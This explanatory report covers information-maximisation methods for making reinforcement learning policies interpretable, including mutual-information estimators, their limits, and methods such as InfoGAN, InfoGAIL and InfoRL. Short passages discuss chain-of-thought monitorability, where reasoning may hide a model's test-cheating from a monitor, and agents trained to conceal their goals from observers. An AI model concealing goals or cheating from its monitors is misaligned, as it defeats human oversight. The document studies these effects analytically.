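# Information-maximisation approaches to interpretable reinforcement learning policies

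## What the information term measures and what it could make readable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Information-maximisation methods add a second reward to the one for doing the task. The agent earns it when one variable becomes informative about another, for example when its movements reveal its goal. Researchers hope this will make the agent easier to understand for people who watch it or examine its internal workings.

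At each time step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state. For a walking robot the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, and the action the torques on them. The policy, π(a∣s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory (τ), and the reward it collects in total is the return:

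R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number up to 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. This objective doesn't measure how easy a policy is to understand, so it treats two policies with the same return as equally good even if one is baffling.

In a tiny problem, the policy can be a table with one line per state. Larger problems need a neural network. In *InfoRL*, Hayat, Singh and Namboodiri (2019) control simulated walking robots with networks that are small by current standards, with two inner layers of 256 units each. The connections between those two layers alone are described by 65,536 numbers, none of which has to represent anything a person would name. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) write in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* that it is hard to tell what patterns such a network has learned, which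 features of the state matter most and how the network combines them into an action. They add that where mistakes have serious consequences, people often deploy a simpler algorithm and accept worse performance.

Many researchers have tried to do better than that. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divides the attempts into policies that are readable by their form, such as rules or decision trees, and explanations that someone produces after training for a policy that stays opaque. The information approach keeps the network and changes what training rewards:

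objective = expected return + λ × information

The information weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents on a sum of this kind. A positive weight encouraged an agent to reveal its goal, and a negative weight encouraged it to hide the goal.

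### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The information term comes from the theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its starting point is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable X before anyone has looked at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat (1 bit is about 0.693 nats). Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, explains the quantities with an endless deck of playing cards. The suit of the next card is one of four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits, the same as two yes-or-no questions. Now somebody reveals the colour. Two suits remain possible and the uncertainty drops to 1 bit. That remainder, averaged over everything the second variable Y could turn out to be, is the conditional entropy:

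H(X∣Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log p(x∣y)

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X∣Y)

The colour therefore carries 1 bit about the suit. The number on the card carries 0 bits, since suits and numbers are independent. Mutual information detects any kind of dependence, whereas a correlation coefficient can miss nonlinear relationships. It is also symmetric, so the suit carries 1 bit about the colour. Because of this symmetry, a designer who wants a code to determine an agent's behaviour can measure success by how well the code can be inferred from the behaviour.

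The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x))

It is the average extra surprise, per observation, of someone who believes q when the truth is p. Suppose a trickster has removed all the black cards and the player still believes in an ordinary deck. The divergence is 1 bit per card, and after 100 draws the player has watched something happen that ought to have had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not a true distance, because swapping p and q generally changes the answer. Mutual information is an average of such divergences:

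I(X;Y) = Σ p(y) D(p(x∣y)‖p(x))

In words, it is how far learning Y moves a well-founded belief about X, on average.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y∣Z), measures how much Y tells a reader about X when the reader already knows Z. It is the mutual information between X and Y calculated separately for each value of Z and then averaged, and it can be smaller or larger than I(X;Y). For example, an agent may be equally likely to want to go east or west and, independently, equally likely to face north or south. Turning left takes it west if it faces north and east if it faces south, so the turn alone gives no information about the goal. An observer who also sees which way the agent is facing gets one bit of information about the goal from the same turn.

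### A policy that follows its code nine times in ten

Suppose a designer adds a latent code C to a policy's inputs and sets it by a fair coin toss before each episode. One value should mean "go left" and the other "go right". After training, the agent goes in the indicated direction in 90% of episodes for each value of the code.

An observer who sees the direction A but not the code starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the code. When the agent goes left, the observer should believe in the "left" code with probability 0.9. The uncertainty that remains is

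H(C∣A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

and the information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Perfect obedience would give 1 bit, and a policy that ignores the code would give 0. MacKay (2003) does the same sum for a disk drive that corrupts one stored bit in ten and finds that each bit can carry about 0.53 bits of reliable information. The divergence formula agrees: with the code set to "left" the probabilities of going left and right are 0.9 and 0.1, averaged over both codes they are 0.5 and 0.5, and the divergence between these distributions is again 0.531 bits.

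Information falls quickly as obedience drops, to 0.92 bits at 99% obedience and only 0.19 bits at 75%. At 90% obedience, an episode in which the agent follows the code contributes log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits, and one in which it does not contributes log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. Negative values are legitimate, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, since only the average has to be zero or more. A training algorithm that uses these values as per-episode rewards therefore gives the agent many small bonuses and a few large penalties.

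A policy that goes *right* on "left" and *left* on "right" nine times in ten also scores 0.531 bits, because the formula depends only on probabilities, not on what the words mean. This matters a good deal for interpretability. Maximising the term can tie a code firmly to some behaviour, but chance or the designer's other choices determine which behaviour each label gets.

### From infomax to a choice of variables

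The idea of training a network to maximise mutual information predates deep reinforcement learning. *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* (Linsker, 1987) proposed that each layer should preserve as much information as possible about the signal that reaches it, given noise and certain constraints. *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems* (Linsker, 1988) applied this "infomax" principle to simple linear filters. When neighbouring inputs resemble each other, some of the best filters respond positively to the centre of a patch and negatively to its surroundings, much like cells in biological vision. The constraints are essential because, if the filter's weights can grow without limit, the noise ceases to matter and the information grows without limit too. Linsker did not have a human reader in mind. The network never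 reconstructs its input, and the theory has no standard for judging a reconstruction.

Readability became a goal later. Hayat and colleagues trace their method to InfoGAN, a 2016 generative network trained to maximise the information between a random code and the output, so that the code would separate the factors that vary in the data. An agent has more variables to choose from, so the designer has to decide which two to couple and who will infer one from the other.

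| Variables to couple | Information term | Who reads the result | What the reader wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code C and trajectory τ | I(C;τ) | An operator who sets the code | Which way of doing the task the agent will use |
| Goal G and action A, in a known state S | I(G;A∣S) | A person or another agent who watches | What the agent is trying to reach |
| Internal feature F and environment state S | I(F;S) | An engineer who examines the network | What the network registers about its surroundings |
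| Written reasoning Z and output O, for a known prompt X | I(Z;O∣X) | A human or model that monitors the reasoning | What the output will be like |

A code needs the extra term because, as Hayat and colleagues point out, a policy can ignore a code it receives as input. For goals, the right formula depends on what the observer can see. Strouse and colleagues note that an observer may not have access to actions when they are the torques on a robot's joints, so they also consider I(S;G), the information that the visited states alone give about the goal. With this version, the observer doesn't need to see the actions, but the training procedure has to keep count of how often the agent visits each state under each goal.

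With internal features, the quantity that training maximises can differ from the one the designer cares about. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, wanted features that capture where the ball, the enemies and the player are in a video game. Their method does not use those positions during training. It maximises the information shared between features of consecutive frames, which they expected to preserve information about objects and discard background texture. They checked for the positions after training with probes, which are small linear models that learn to predict a known quantity from the features. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), which studies teams of agents, uses a more direct method, training a decoder to reconstruct the global state from the agents' internal representation.

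For language models, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, treat the model as a policy that writes a chain of thought, meaning the text before its final answer, and then the answer. A monitor usually cares about one attribute of the output, Y, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The information then splits in two:

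I(O;Z∣X) = I(Y;Z∣X) + I(O;Z∣Y,X)

A chain of thought might determine the program's variable names and layout but contain no hint of the cheating. All its information would then fall in the second part, where it is useless to this monitor. Anwar and colleagues conclude that some mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring the reasoning to help.

Strouse and colleagues make a similar reservation about goals. If the information is zero, no observer can guess the goal better than chance. If it is high, an observer with limited powers, such as one who can only apply a linear rule to what it sees, may still fail to decode the goal. Simplifying the display for such an observer cannot add information, because I(X;g(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function g (the data processing inequality, given by Chodrow). Information therefore sets an upper limit on how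 accurately a reader can predict the agent's behaviour or goal, but does not guarantee any accuracy. This report uses *clarity* to mean that accuracy for a named reader, human or model, given what that reader sees.

A designer can also penalise information instead of rewarding it. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts λ × I(S;A), the information between states and actions, from the reward. This is related to the information bottleneck, which penalises the information a policy takes from its input. A heavy penalty favours a policy that repeats one mix of actions nearly everywhere and departs from it only where the extra reward outweighs the penalty. The paper aims to model decision-making with limited resources, but such a policy could also help a reader, because a habit with a few exceptions takes less learning than a separate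 rule for every state. Penalising information does not always make a policy more readable, though. Strouse and colleagues penalise the information between goal and action, which produces agents that hide their goals.

*MaxInfoRL* (Bhavya, Coros and colleagues, 2025) maximises information gain for a different purpose, to steer an agent's exploration towards experiences from which it can learn about its task.

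### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and found no consensus on how to classify them. In work on information terms, "interpretable" has at least three meanings, and a method can make a policy more interpretable in one sense without doing so in the others.

Hayat and colleagues call behaviour "interpretable" when a person can select it by a label, setting the code to choose how the agent does the task. This gives the person control but requires no insight into why the agent moves as it does. It can even make the agent harder to predict for someone who doesn't know the code. The information between code and action also equals H(A) − H(A∣C), so one way to raise it is to make behaviour more varied across codes. In the left-right example, if the agent always obeys the code, an operator who knows the code can predict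 every move, while a bystander who doesn't has an even chance of guessing each one.

A second meaning is that an engineer can inspect the policy's internals. A set of rules qualifies because anyone can read it line by line. Features that a linear probe can decode qualify in a weaker sense, because the probe shows that a quantity is present but not whether the policy acts on it. Anand and colleagues, for instance, trained and probed a network that encodes game frames, with no policy attached.

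In the third meaning, *interpretable behaviour* is behaviour that an observer can anticipate, so it depends on the observer as much as on the agent. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) traces its various notions to one source, the gap between what the human believes about a robot and the robot's actual model or plan. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes legibility, predictability and explicability. The behaviour so far, τ̂, is legible when it makes the true goal g probable (high P(g∣τ̂)). It is predictable when the observer can correctly foresee the rest, τ′ (high P(τ′∣τ̂) under the observer's model of the agent). It is explicable when it is close to some plan the observer would have expected.

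Legibility and explicability can conflict. Sreedharan and colleagues imagine an office robot that can move down, left or right but never up, and a manager who thinks it may be fetching either coffee or mail. One path takes the robot below the mail, so it can no longer reach it. Under the usual formula, this path is highly legible because coffee is the only goal left. It is also inexplicable, because nobody would expect a robot to fetch coffee that way. If the manager suspects that the robot has other errands or has broken down, the path is not legible either. Sreedharan and colleagues address this by giving the observer an extra hypothesis, "I do not know what this agent is doing", which assigns every behaviour the same small probability.

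The example is relevant to the mutual information between goal and action, which is averaged over a list of goals written by the designer. Its value is the same whether or not an observer has the same list in mind.

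## Estimating the information so that it can serve as a reward

The left-right policy has two codes and two behaviours, so one line of arithmetic gives its information. For a neural policy the sum is much harder. The information between code and trajectory is H(C) − H(C∣τ). The designer knows the first term, having chosen how to draw the codes, but the second depends on the true posterior p(c∣τ), the probability of each code given what the reader saw. Bayes' rule expresses it as

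p(c∣τ) = p(c) p(τ∣c) / Σ p(c′) p(τ∣c′)

Computing the exact posterior over codes is feasible when there are few codes and the reader sees every state and action. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under every code, so they cancel in Bayes' rule and leave only the policy's action probabilities. A continuous code makes the computation harder because the sum over codes becomes an integral. If the reader sees only where the agent ended up, the formula needs the total probability of all paths that lead there, which depends on environment dynamics that the designer usually doesn't know.

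Language models have the same problem. Calculating the information between a model's written reasoning and its output requires comparing the output's probability given one chain of thought with its marginal probability. The model already computes the first, but the second is an average over every chain of thought the model might have written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, which is too many to enumerate.

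### A lower bound from a guesser

Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, replace the true posterior with a learned one. In the case of codes, a second network Q(c∣τ), the posterior network or guesser, looks at the behaviour and assigns a probability to each code. The derivation begins with the definition:

I(C;τ) = H(C) + E[log p(c∣τ)]

Here E is the average over codes and the trajectories they produce. Multiplying and dividing by Q inside the logarithm changes nothing:

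I(C;τ) = H(C) + E[log Q(c∣τ)] + E[log (p(c∣τ)/Q(c∣τ))]

The last term is the KL divergence between the true posterior and the guesser's, averaged over trajectories. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(C;τ) ≥ H(C) + E[log Q(c∣τ)]

The gap equals the divergence dropped in the last step, so it is zero when Q equals the true posterior. The designer can evaluate the bound without any knowledge of the environment by drawing a code, running an episode and recording the probability the guesser assigned to that code.

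The same formula gives each episode a reward of log Q(c∣τ) − log p(c). *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) notes that, with N equally likely codes, this reward is 0 when the guesser guesses uniformly and log N when it guesses perfectly. The paper also converts the average reward, in bits, into an effective number of codes by raising 2 to that power. Training alternates between supervised learning, which makes the guesser better at naming the code, and reinforcement learning, which makes the policy's code easier to guess from its behaviour.

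*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) already used the bound in this field. Its hidden variable is a sequence of actions, which the environment turns into a new state, and the guesser predicts the actions from that state. When the hidden variable is a code, *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives the guesser only single state-action pairs, because processing whole trajectories takes too much computation.

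The policy that follows its code nine times in ten shows how much the estimate depends on the guesser. The code has 1 bit of entropy, and the true information is 0.53 bits.

| Probabilities the guesser gives to the indicated code and the other | Average log₂ Q | Estimate (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% (calibrated) | −0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% (timid) | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
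| 99% and 1% (overconfident) | −0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 99.99% and 0.01% (extremely overconfident) | −1.33 | −0.33 | 0.86 |

The behaviour is the same in every row, and all four guessers favour the right code in 90% of episodes. They differ only in confidence, which a designer who tracks accuracy alone will miss. The estimate in the last row is negative, which shows that the guesser is bad, because mutual information cannot be negative. Barber and Agakov also got a few negative values when they used the bound to compare decoders for mobile-phone signals.

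For any fixed guesser scored on new episodes, the reward can underestimate the true information on average but cannot overestimate it. A policy therefore can't inflate its expected reward by finding behaviour that confuses the guesser. The reward can be too high, however, if the guesser has memorised the episodes that the designer scores it on.

The entropy term needs more care when the hidden variable is not a code. In *Escaping Local Views*, the decoder reconstructs states, so the term is the entropy of the states. The paper treats this entropy as constant while the encoder and decoder learn, so that minimising the reconstruction error maximises the bound. But the entropy can change when the policy changes, because the agents visit different states. If they learn to stay in one corner, the states vary less and are easier to reconstruct, so the error falls even if the representation carries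 no more information than before.

A penalty on information calls for an upper bound instead. Pushing a lower bound down may achieve nothing except a worse guesser. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give one that works when the conditional distribution p(y∣x) is known, as it is for a policy that outputs action probabilities:

I(X;Y) ≤ E[D(p(y∣x)‖q(y))]

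Here q(y) is any guess at the overall distribution of Y, and a poor guess makes the estimate too high. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) pairs the guesser's lower bound with a different upper bound, whose gap is the same divergence with its arguments swapped.

### Picking the true partner from a line-up

A guesser has to assign a probability to every possible value of the hidden variable. That is easy for 64 codes and very hard for a video frame. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, set an easier task. A network sees x and K candidates for y. One of them really occurred with x, the other K − 1 are random draws, and the network has to find the true partner. It gives each pair a positive score f(x,y), which it converts into probabilities:

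probability of candidate i = f(x,yᵢ) / Σ f(x,yⱼ)

The loss L, called InfoNCE, is the average of −log of the probability given to the true partner. The information estimate is

I(X;Y) ≥ log K − L

This follows from the guesser's bound. The true partner's position in the line-up can be treated as a code with K equally likely values, so its entropy is log K. If a guesser's average log score is −L, then x and the candidates together carry at least log K − L of information about the position. The candidates alone carry none, because each of them looks like a random draw. All the information comes from comparing them with x, and x depends on the line-up only through its true partner, so the information cannot exceed I(X;Y).

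In the same formula, L is never negative because no probability exceeds 1, so the estimate never exceeds log K, however much information there is. With 16 candidates, the limit is 2.77 nats, or 4 bits. Each doubling of K raises the limit by only 0.69 nats, so reaching a limit of 10 nats requires about 22,000 candidates. The limit applies to any method built this way, including the estimator of Anwar and colleagues, which compares 16 chains of thought per prompt.

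The estimate can also be too low well before it reaches the ceiling. For example, if a policy always obeys a two-valued code, the true information is 1 bit. With two candidates, the random one matches the true one half the time, and even a perfect network can then only guess between them, so the estimate is 0.5 bits. With 16 candidates, it is 0.95 bits.

Poole and colleagues gave the first proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound (the original derivation relied on an approximation). They also showed that a designer who knows p(y∣x) needs no scoring network, because that probability is already the best possible score. The lower bound then divides p(yᵢ∣xᵢ) by the average of p(yᵢ∣xⱼ) over all K sampled values of x, including xᵢ. Leaving xᵢ out of the average gives an upper bound from the same samples, and the true information lies between the expected values of the two bounds. The upper bound can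 be very loose, and it is infinite if a sampled output has zero probability under every other code in the sample.

All of this assumes that the wrong candidates are independent draws. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that without independence InfoNCE is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. Reinforcement learning easily violates the assumption, since neighbouring moments of one episode resemble each other. Dependent samples can make the estimate unreliable and still let the network learn useful features. In a speech experiment by van den Oord and colleagues, a linear classifier on the learned features identified speech sounds with 64.6% accuracy when the wrong candidates came from recordings of various speakers, and 65.2% when they came only from the same recording.

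### Why large amounts are hard to measure

A better estimator cannot remove the difficulty altogether. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider every procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that when N is at least 50, the bound from any such procedure will be no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96. This limit is 18.8 nats for a thousand samples and 32.6 for a million.

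The reason is a variant of the birthday problem. Suppose 1,000 samples of a variable contain no repeats. The sample would look much the same whether the variable had infinitely many possible values or only a few million equally likely ones. A guarantee that holds for all distributions has to allow for the smaller number, which limits the entropy it can certify. The same limit applies to mutual information between discrete variables, which cannot exceed the entropy of either one. McAllester and Stratos extend the limit to continuous variables by dividing them into bins.

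Codes mostly avoid this problem because the designer knows their entropy without estimating it. Sixty-four equally likely codes, for example, have an entropy of 4.16 nats. Only the guesser's average log score has to be estimated, and McAllester and Stratos show that the error in this estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. By their formula, if a guesser never gives any code a probability below 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 independent episodes are enough to estimate its average score to within 0.09 nats with 95% confidence. The limit matters much more for internal features and environment states, whose entropy is large and unknown.

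McAllester and Stratos also tested estimators on artificial data, using pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables with known mutual information. Every estimator trained on batches of 128 samples, so the contrastive estimates could not exceed 4.85 nats.

| True information (nats) | Contrastive | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
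| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

These are best-case results, since McAllester and Stratos tuned each method's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the known answer. MINE (2018) trains a network to give high scores T to true pairs and low scores to mismatched ones, then estimates the information as E[T] over true pairs minus log E[exp(T)] over mismatched pairs. The last column shows McAllester and Stratos's own method, which fits one model to X alone and another to X given Y, estimates an entropy from each, and subtracts the second from the first. It was by far the most accurate here, but it doesn't guarantee an upper or lower bound on the information, because each model overestimates its entropy and the difference between two overestimates can be too high or too low.

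Unlike the contrastive estimate, MINE's estimate has no ceiling, but it is unstable. The average of exp(T) depends heavily on rare mismatched pairs with very high scores, and a batch usually contains none of them. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that for a close relative of MINE with ideal scores, the variance of an estimate from n samples is at least (exp(I) − 1)/n. If the true information is 10 nats and the batch holds 128 samples, the standard deviation is at least 13 nats, more than the true value. They prove a similar result for MINE in the limit of large batches.

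An estimator that is off by a constant factor could still guide training correctly, so Song and Ermon also checked whether estimates have the basic properties of mutual information. Using partly masked images, they tested whether independent variables score zero, whether adding a processed copy of the data leaves the estimate unchanged, and whether two independent pairs score twice as much as one. None of the four estimators passed all three tests. Once much of the image was visible, the contrastive method and MINE gave roughly the same value for two pairs as for one. Estimates from separate generative models of the variables doubled almost perfectly, but were nonzero for independent variables. Song and Ermon conclude that the practical success of these methods may have little to do with maximising mutual information.

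The SMILE estimator reduces variance by limiting how extreme a score can be when averaging over mismatched pairs. In one benchmark, it had nearly a hundredth of the variance of an estimator related to MINE, at similar bias. Ordinary InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed 6 bits with batches of 64, but a more recent estimator, InfoNCE-anchor, avoids this limit. In tests on Gaussian data, images and text in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025), its estimates at that batch size were the closest to the true values, which ranged from 2 to 10 bits, among the methods compared.

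Estimating mutual information in general remains an open problem. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found no method that works across all the conditions it tested. Generative estimators did better on high-dimensional data with high mutual information, but they required complex modelling even for simple relationships. Methods based on distances between neighbouring samples, which need little computation, remained the best choice for small, low-dimensional samples with low mutual information. Designers who can choose which variables to couple therefore have a good reason to prefer a small discrete code.

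### Telling a clearer policy from a better guesser

An information reward can rise even when the policy does not change. In the left-right example, replacing the timid guesser with the calibrated one raises the reward from 0.20 to 0.53 bits, though the policy's actions stay the same. A designer can detect this by saving the policy at several points in training, recording the same number of episodes from each version, and training a guesser from scratch on each set. The guessers' scores on episodes held out of their training are then comparable. If those scores are flat while the reward rose during training, the rise came from a better guesser.

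The split must keep each episode whole. A code stays fixed throughout an episode, so a guesser trained on some of an episode's steps may match the remaining steps to them and output the memorised code. To check for such leaks, one can reassign the codes among episodes at random and train a new guesser, which should score about zero or slightly below if nothing leaks. McAllester and Stratos ran the same check on their estimator with news articles and got an estimate of 120 bits of shared information for related pairs and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs.

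A low reward can be mistaken for a sign of unclear behaviour. When an agent reaches somewhere new, the guesser has not been trained on that place and guesses badly, so the agent receives less reward even if its behaviour is perfectly distinctive. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues demonstrated this in a four-room grid world of 104 cells, with 128 codes, no task reward, and a guesser that saw only the final cell. Agents trained on the plain information reward never exceeded about 30 effective codes and barely left the first room.

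To fix this, Strouse, Baumli and colleagues trained several guessers and measured their disagreement as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If one guesser predicts 90/10 and another predicts 10/90, the average is 50/50 and the disagreement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both predict 50/50, the disagreement is zero. Disagreement means that the guessers lack data, which more visits can fix. Shared uncertainty suggests that different codes lead to the same behaviour, and only a change in the policy will help. When disagreement was added to the reward, agents explored all four rooms and the best runs reached about 90 effective codes. Using several guessers without this bonus helped only a little.

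The same comparison works as a check after training. Several new guessers, trained on the same recorded episodes from different random starting points, should reach similar held-out scores. If they don't, at least some of them are far from the true posterior. Because each score estimates a lower bound, the highest is the most informative, provided the designer picks the best guesser on one set of episodes and reports its score on another. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the guessers are close to the true posterior, because guessers with the same architecture can fail in the same way. At least one should therefore have a different design.

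A contrastive estimate that settles at log K, where K is the number of candidates, may be capped below the true information. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) predicts that this will happen after a few passes through the data whenever the network is powerful enough and the true information exceeds log K. The reward then hardly distinguishes a policy with 3 nats from one with 30, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. If doubling the number of candidates raises the estimate by about 0.69 nats, the cap was limiting it. If the estimate barely moves, something else was. With a discrete code and a guesser, by contrast, a score close to H(C) is a good sign, because the behaviour then identifies the code almost perfectly.

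## Training a policy whose way of doing a task is chosen by a code

Training with a code began in image generation. A generative adversarial network has a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Nothing in this training ties any one random number to a feature a person would recognise, such as the slant of a handwritten digit. In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) set aside a few of the numbers as a code and rewarded the generator when a posterior network could recover the code from the image. The reward was Barber and Agakov's lower bound, multiplied by λ.

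For handwritten digits, the researchers used one code with ten equally likely values and two continuous codes between −1 and 1. After training on unlabelled images, the ten-valued code mostly determined which digit appeared, one continuous code tilted it, and the other changed its width. Once the researchers had matched each of the ten values to a digit, they could use the code to classify digits with 5% error. The information estimate quickly rose to 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten values. In an ordinary network with the same code but no information reward, the code and image shared little information, and changing the code altered the images in no clear way.

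Chen and colleagues still made some choices by hand. For faces and chairs, they trained five times and displayed the run that looked most like the results of earlier, supervised methods. They also used different settings for each factor they wanted to show. For chairs, λ on the continuous code was 10 when the code represented rotation and 0.05 when it represented width.

### Why the code needs its own reward

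When the task reward doesn't depend on the code c, some policy that ignores c earns at least as much return as any policy π(a∣s,c) that uses it. Suppose an agent earns a return of 100 by going left under one code and 98 by going right under the other. Its average return is 99, and it can raise this to 100 by going left under both. If both ways earn 100, going left every time earns the same return, and the network has only one behaviour to learn.

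In practice, policies sometimes ignore their codes. In *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020), Kumar, Kumar and colleagues gave an agent six codes and the task of crossing a square arena to the opposite corner. With soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, nearly every trajectory ran straight to the goal whatever the code. With an information reward, each code produced a different path. The collapse can also be partial. *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that different codes sometimes produced very similar skills, and adds an information reward to separate them.

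### Imitating drivers with two habits

In InfoGAIL, Li and colleagues applied the idea to behaviour instead of images. Their agent learned through GAIL, an imitation method in which a discriminator compares the agent's state-action pairs with an expert's, and the agent earns reward for pairs that look like the expert's. When the demonstrations contain several habits, GAIL tends to blend them. InfoGAIL draws a code for each episode and adds the information reward, so that each value of the code can correspond to one habit. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) proposed a very similar objective at about the same time.

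In the first, deliberately simple test, an agent moved around a plane at constant speed, choosing its direction based on its five latest positions. The unlabelled demonstrations traced three different circles, and InfoGAIL learned one circle for each of its three codes. Plain GAIL, which received the same code without the information reward, drew circular paths but didn't separate the three kinds. Behaviour cloning, which learns to predict the expert's action in each state, drifted off the circles as its errors accumulated.

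Li and colleagues then used a racing simulator in which the agent received camera images of the road. In one task, the human driver took a bend in either the inside or the outside lane. In the other, the driver passed a car on either the left or the right. Each task had 80 demonstrations of 100 frames, and the code had two values. The policy was initialised with behaviour cloning and also received a constant reward for every step until it crashed or left the road. After training, the two code values produced clearly different paths in both tasks, with a few exceptions. A policy trained with plain GAIL passed the other car on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which judges only single state-action pairs, so the agent can match most of the expert pairs without driving a trajectory that any expert would.

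They also ran InfoGAIL's posterior network on the human demonstrations to see whether it had learned the drivers' habits. In the passing task, it assigned 81.9% of the expert's steps to the correct side, compared with 50% by chance. Two other methods that use no labels did much worse, with 55.4% for k-means clustering and 61.7% for principal component analysis. Two methods trained on labelled examples did better, with 85.8% for a support vector machine and 90.8% for a convolutional network. In the turning task, the posterior network classified almost every step correctly. These are strong results for habits that nobody had labelled, though the researchers had chosen tasks with exactly two habits each.

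Another table in the same paper gives average driving distances of 1,227 for "InfoGAIL", 1,204 for the human driver and 914 for GAIL. Despite the "InfoGAIL" label, Li and colleagues used no latent code in those runs. They were testing other changes to the training, such as an added reward for speed. The distances therefore don't show how a code affects performance.

*Situated GAIL* (2019) points out that InfoGAIL's discriminator never receives the code, so it can't apply a different reward for each code value. The code can select among ways of doing one task, but it isn't suited to selecting among tasks that need different rewards.

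### InfoRL

Hayat and colleagues took the remaining step in 2019 and replaced the imitation reward with an ordinary task reward. Their algorithm, InfoRL, repeats this loop:

1. Draw a batch of codes at random from a fixed distribution.
2. Run the policy with each code and record the trajectories.
3. Sample state-action pairs from the trajectories, and let the posterior network guess the code from each pair.
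4. Give each pair a reward of r(s,a) + λ × guess score. The score is higher when the guess is closer to the true code.
5. Update the policy by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the previous one.
6. Update the posterior network to reduce the squared error of its guesses.

After training, an operator can set the code by hand and no longer needs the posterior network.

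Hayat and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with modified rewards. The four-legged "ant", originally rewarded for speed in one fixed direction, now earned reward for speed in any direction away from its starting point. The two-legged walker and humanoid, originally rewarded more for moving faster, now earned a fixed reward of 1 for every time step in which they advanced by more than a threshold. A robot arm that originally had to reach a single target now had two, three or four targets with equal rewards.

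For the ant and the two walking robots, the code was a number between 0 and 1. The researchers ran ten episodes at each of 31 code values from −0.25 to 1.25, a wider range than in training. The ant's heading varied with the code, and so did the speed of the walker and the humanoid. For the arm, they used as many code values as targets and ran 100 episodes with each. The values clearly separated the targets in all three versions.

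So the method can use the code to control a known way in which behaviour can vary. The rewritten rewards were the same for every variant, so an ant could follow its code without losing reward. In the original walker task, a slow gait gets less reward than a fast one, so following a "slow" code would reduce return. Hayat and colleagues did not compare returns with plain PPO, so even on the rewritten tasks we don't know whether the information term slowed learning or lowered the final return. They also didn't train a policy that received the code with λ set to zero, which would have shown how much of the separation came from the information term.

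The InfoRL paper presents its method as a way to understand a task better by going through the available options, and as a step towards understanding how a reinforcement learning algorithm reaches its goal. It tests neither claim with human participants. The plots are easy to read because the researchers had designed the reward to leave a particular quantity free to vary, so they knew to put it on the vertical axis. Someone using an unfamiliar policy would have to work out what the code changes.

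### The shortcut of guessing from single steps

Like InfoGAIL, InfoRL trains its posterior network on single state-action pairs, although it aims to maximise the information between the code and the whole trajectory. This saves computation and gives the policy more frequent feedback. Guessing the code from the whole trajectory yields only one score per episode, so training has to determine which of perhaps a thousand actions earned it. One step was enough to guess the code for InfoRL's walking robots because the standard simulators include the robot's own velocity in the state.

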